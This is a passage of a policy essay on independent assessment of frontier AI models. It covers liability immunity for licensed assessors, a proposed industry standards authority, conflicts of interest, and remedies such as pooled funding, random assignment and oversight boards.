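The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct". The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and can't demand the IVO's documents until the court has ruled on any early motion to dismiss. Under the bill, an IVO that followed the law and the Under Secretary's guidance has not committed willful misconduct.

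The definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. An IVO meets it only if it acts intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knows it has no justification, and disregards a known or obvious risk that is very likely to outweigh the benefits. Even extreme carelessness doesn't qualify. The exception also covers only injuries to people, so if a model caused $20 billion of damage in a cyberattack without injuring anyone, the victims could not sue an IVO that had deliberately hidden the danger.

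The case for immunity is that nobody would become an IVO without it. An IVO that earns a few million dollars a year can't pay for a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage, and probably couldn't buy insurance for it. The threat of a lawsuit might drive away the most careful organizations first, since they have more to lose than a new company with no assets. IVOs that stayed might fill their reports with so many disclaimers that nobody could use them. Immunity for the IVO also doesn't protect the developer, which has far more money and caused the problem.

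The case against shielding assessors from lawsuits is that fear of being sued makes them careful. If a developer goes bankrupt after a disaster, as the French breast implant maker PIP did, its assessor may be the only company left to sue. Lawsuits can also reveal how an assessor worked. If assessors had to carry liability insurance, insurers would want to check their methods, which would add oversight at no cost to the government.

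Lawsuits over catastrophes would probably deter dishonest assessors less than these critics hope. Suppose an IVO with $20 million in assets hides a failing that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Even if a catastrophe were certain to cost it everything in court, its expected loss would be $200,000 a year, or about $1 million over five years, which is less than the $3 million that honesty costs it in the earlier example. A back-check would deter it more because it can expose the assessor before anybody is hurt.

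Immunity therefore seems acceptable as a way to attract qualified assessors, but the bill grants more than is needed to attract them. Congress could let victims sue for gross negligence and for property damage, and cap damages at an amount assessors could insure against. German law, for example, caps the liability of a listed company's auditor for ordinary negligence at €16 million. An IVO that deliberately hides a danger shouldn't be immune at all.

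### The developers' own standards authority

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms with their funding and under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Nguyen and colleagues describe the plan, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

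The Trump administration was soon considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two companies on the idea.

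Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December they had apparently not launched it.

李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays more of that report. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

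SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The companies had not decided who would have to join or whether SAFA would also test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers.

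Without government backing, SAFA would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. The law requires most American brokerage firms to join FINRA, and the SEC must approve its rules and can overturn its decisions. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can do much damage by leaving. If three companies shared SAFA's costs equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving.

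The possible leaders named in the report include former officials such as Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, know the subject very well. But Barnes runs METR, which SAFA might have to certify as an auditor, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both could step aside from decisions in which they had an interest, but their positions show how hard it is to find experts without conflicts of interest.

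### What the critics want changed

Nguyen and colleagues, writing before the companies dropped government oversight, were open to a body like FINRA if it had the right design. Nguyen was previously the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI advisor at NIST, the US standards agency. They worried that such a body might not be independent even if a government supervised it. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, but public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities may gradually move away from the public's.

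Their main remedy is to separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry should pay for writing the standards, while the companies could pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public should do the evaluations. For example, RAND could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy and Technology in civil rights. They also want companies to promise money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

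A body that tests every frontier model before release would also be an attractive target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. This seems sensible, although a developer's friends in government could use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. Nguyen and colleagues want to set the secrecy rules from the start because secrecy without defined limits tends to spread. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, since foreign regulators have little reason to trust an American body funded by American companies.

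The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could miss the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A scheme would need to avoid all three failures to be worth having. Because SAFA focuses on frontier models, it could easily fall into the second by ignoring everyday harms such as discrimination.

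The center's example of a bad scheme is New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, which seems too narrow to have changed much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. SAFA would face a similar problem if developers could decide which of their models count as frontier models.

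In September, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so they could have to meet standards that their rivals wrote.

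Industry bodies are sometimes strict, however. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, argues that the institute improved safety considerably because every operator knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. But the institute had the backing of a government regulator. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room, and the institute's pressure helped force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

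AI developers have the same reason to worry about each other's accidents. SAFA could also start before Congress acts, and its standards might later become the basis of a law. But if one of its founders refused to delay a profitable model, SAFA would have no regulator to call.

### Pooled funding, random assignment and an overseer

Four remedies for the conflict of interest address different parts of it.

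| Remedy | What it changes | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Developers pay into a fund, so an assessor doesn't lose its fee by failing one of them | A few companies supply all the money and could leave a voluntary fund |
| Random assignment | A developer can't choose a lenient assessor | It needs several assessors of similar ability |
| An overseer of auditors | Somebody repeats part of the work and punishes bad assessors | The overseer needs experts and access too |
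| Government assessors | The assessor has no clients to lose | Officials may face political pressure and earn much less than industry experts |

Pooled funding works on a large scale in medicine. Drug companies pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on new drugs, and they owe the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. But the companies got deadlines for the agency's decisions in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though the agency disputed the data. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposed could create similar pressure, since a company may have a launch date and millions of customers waiting.

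The best-known overseer of auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in one year. The board inspects accounting firms, can fine them, and is funded by mandatory fees on companies and brokers. In its 2023 inspections it found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits was probably lower, but without inspections nobody would know about these failures.

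The overseer didn't remove the original conflict of interest, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's reforms removed it and also used back-checks. The FRONTIER Act could do the same with fairly small changes. Commerce would already collect registration fees from large developers, so Congress could have it also collect the cost of the assessments and assign an IVO to each developer. The developer could object to an IVO with a real conflict, such as a contract with a rival, but couldn't pick the IVO it expected to be lenient.

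Choosing entirely at random may be unwise with so few assessors. If only two IVOs could competently examine a frontier developer and a new one had just entered the market, a random draw would give the newcomer a third of the work. Commerce could let new IVOs do back-checks first, or draw only from those qualified for the job. It could also rotate IVOs every few years. An IVO that knows its successor will read the same records has good reason not to hide anything, though each new team would need months to learn how the company works.

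### Whether there are enough assessors

Demand for assessors is growing quickly. News From The States (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Few people can do the most difficult work, and Nguyen and colleagues note that expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An assessor therefore needs researchers who can develop new tests, in addition to auditors.

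The number of people required may still be manageable. If six developers each needed 20 full-time assessors, and back-checks repeated a fifth of the work, the total would be 144 people. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $144 million, about what OpenAI takes in each day.

It is hard to find assessors who are both qualified and independent. Somebody who spent five years training models at OpenAI would know where to look for problems there, but may also have friends at the company, own shares in it, or hope to return. The shares are the clearest conflict of interest, because an assessor with $5 million in OpenAI stock could lose more than a year's salary if an honest report lowered the stock's value. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, but employees of private companies can't always sell when they want to.

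A rule against hiring anybody who has worked at a frontier developer would exclude many of the best candidates. A narrower rule could bar people only from assessing their former employer. If former employees came equally from five developers, this rule would leave 80 percent of them available to assess any one of those developers. Another rule could bar people from working for a developer within two years of assessing it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering stable careers, and scholarships in exchange for public service, so that people don't treat evaluation as a step toward a job at a developer.

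Assessors can also face pressure from developers who don't pay them. As of 2025, METR did not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but they gave it free access to their models. An evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing unreleased models might soften a report to avoid losing that access. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a legal right to the records, staff and systems they need, which would largely remove this worry while they hold a contract. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

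AI agents could do much of the routine work, such as searching logs, but some of the best agents come from the companies under assessment. An assessor could use Anthropic's model to examine OpenAI, and vice versa. But OpenAI would be unlikely to want its secrets passing through a rival's servers, so the assessor might have to run an open model on its own machines and accept somewhat weaker results.

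### Whether a government body would be freer of pressure

A government assessor doesn't lose a client when it refuses a certificate. It can also have legal powers to demand evidence and can handle weapons secrets that a private company shouldn't see. But ordinary US civil service salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, so Congress would probably have to allow higher pay, as it already does at some financial regulators.

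Governments can also depend on the companies they regulate, even without relying on them for fees. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency's managers had in several cases overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request.

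The pressure may be greater for AI. An American government that wants to stay ahead of China may not want its assessors to delay the best American model, particularly if the military uses it. The stalled executive order suggests that company leaders can also influence policy before an agency exists. A government assessor would be more independent if its director had a fixed term, Congress approved its budget for several years at a time, and it had to publish its conclusions before ministers or officials could change them.

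An international body that certifies countries would be open to a different kind of pressure, because its members would probably pay for it. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021 an outside law firm reported that the Bank's staff had changed China's data after pressure from senior leaders, while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The changes kept China in 78th place when it would have fallen to 85th. One of the senior officials named in the report denied applying improper pressure, but the Bank ended the rankings. If the prospect of falling seven places was enough to get data changed, a powerful country would probably try much harder to keep a certificate that its exports depended on.
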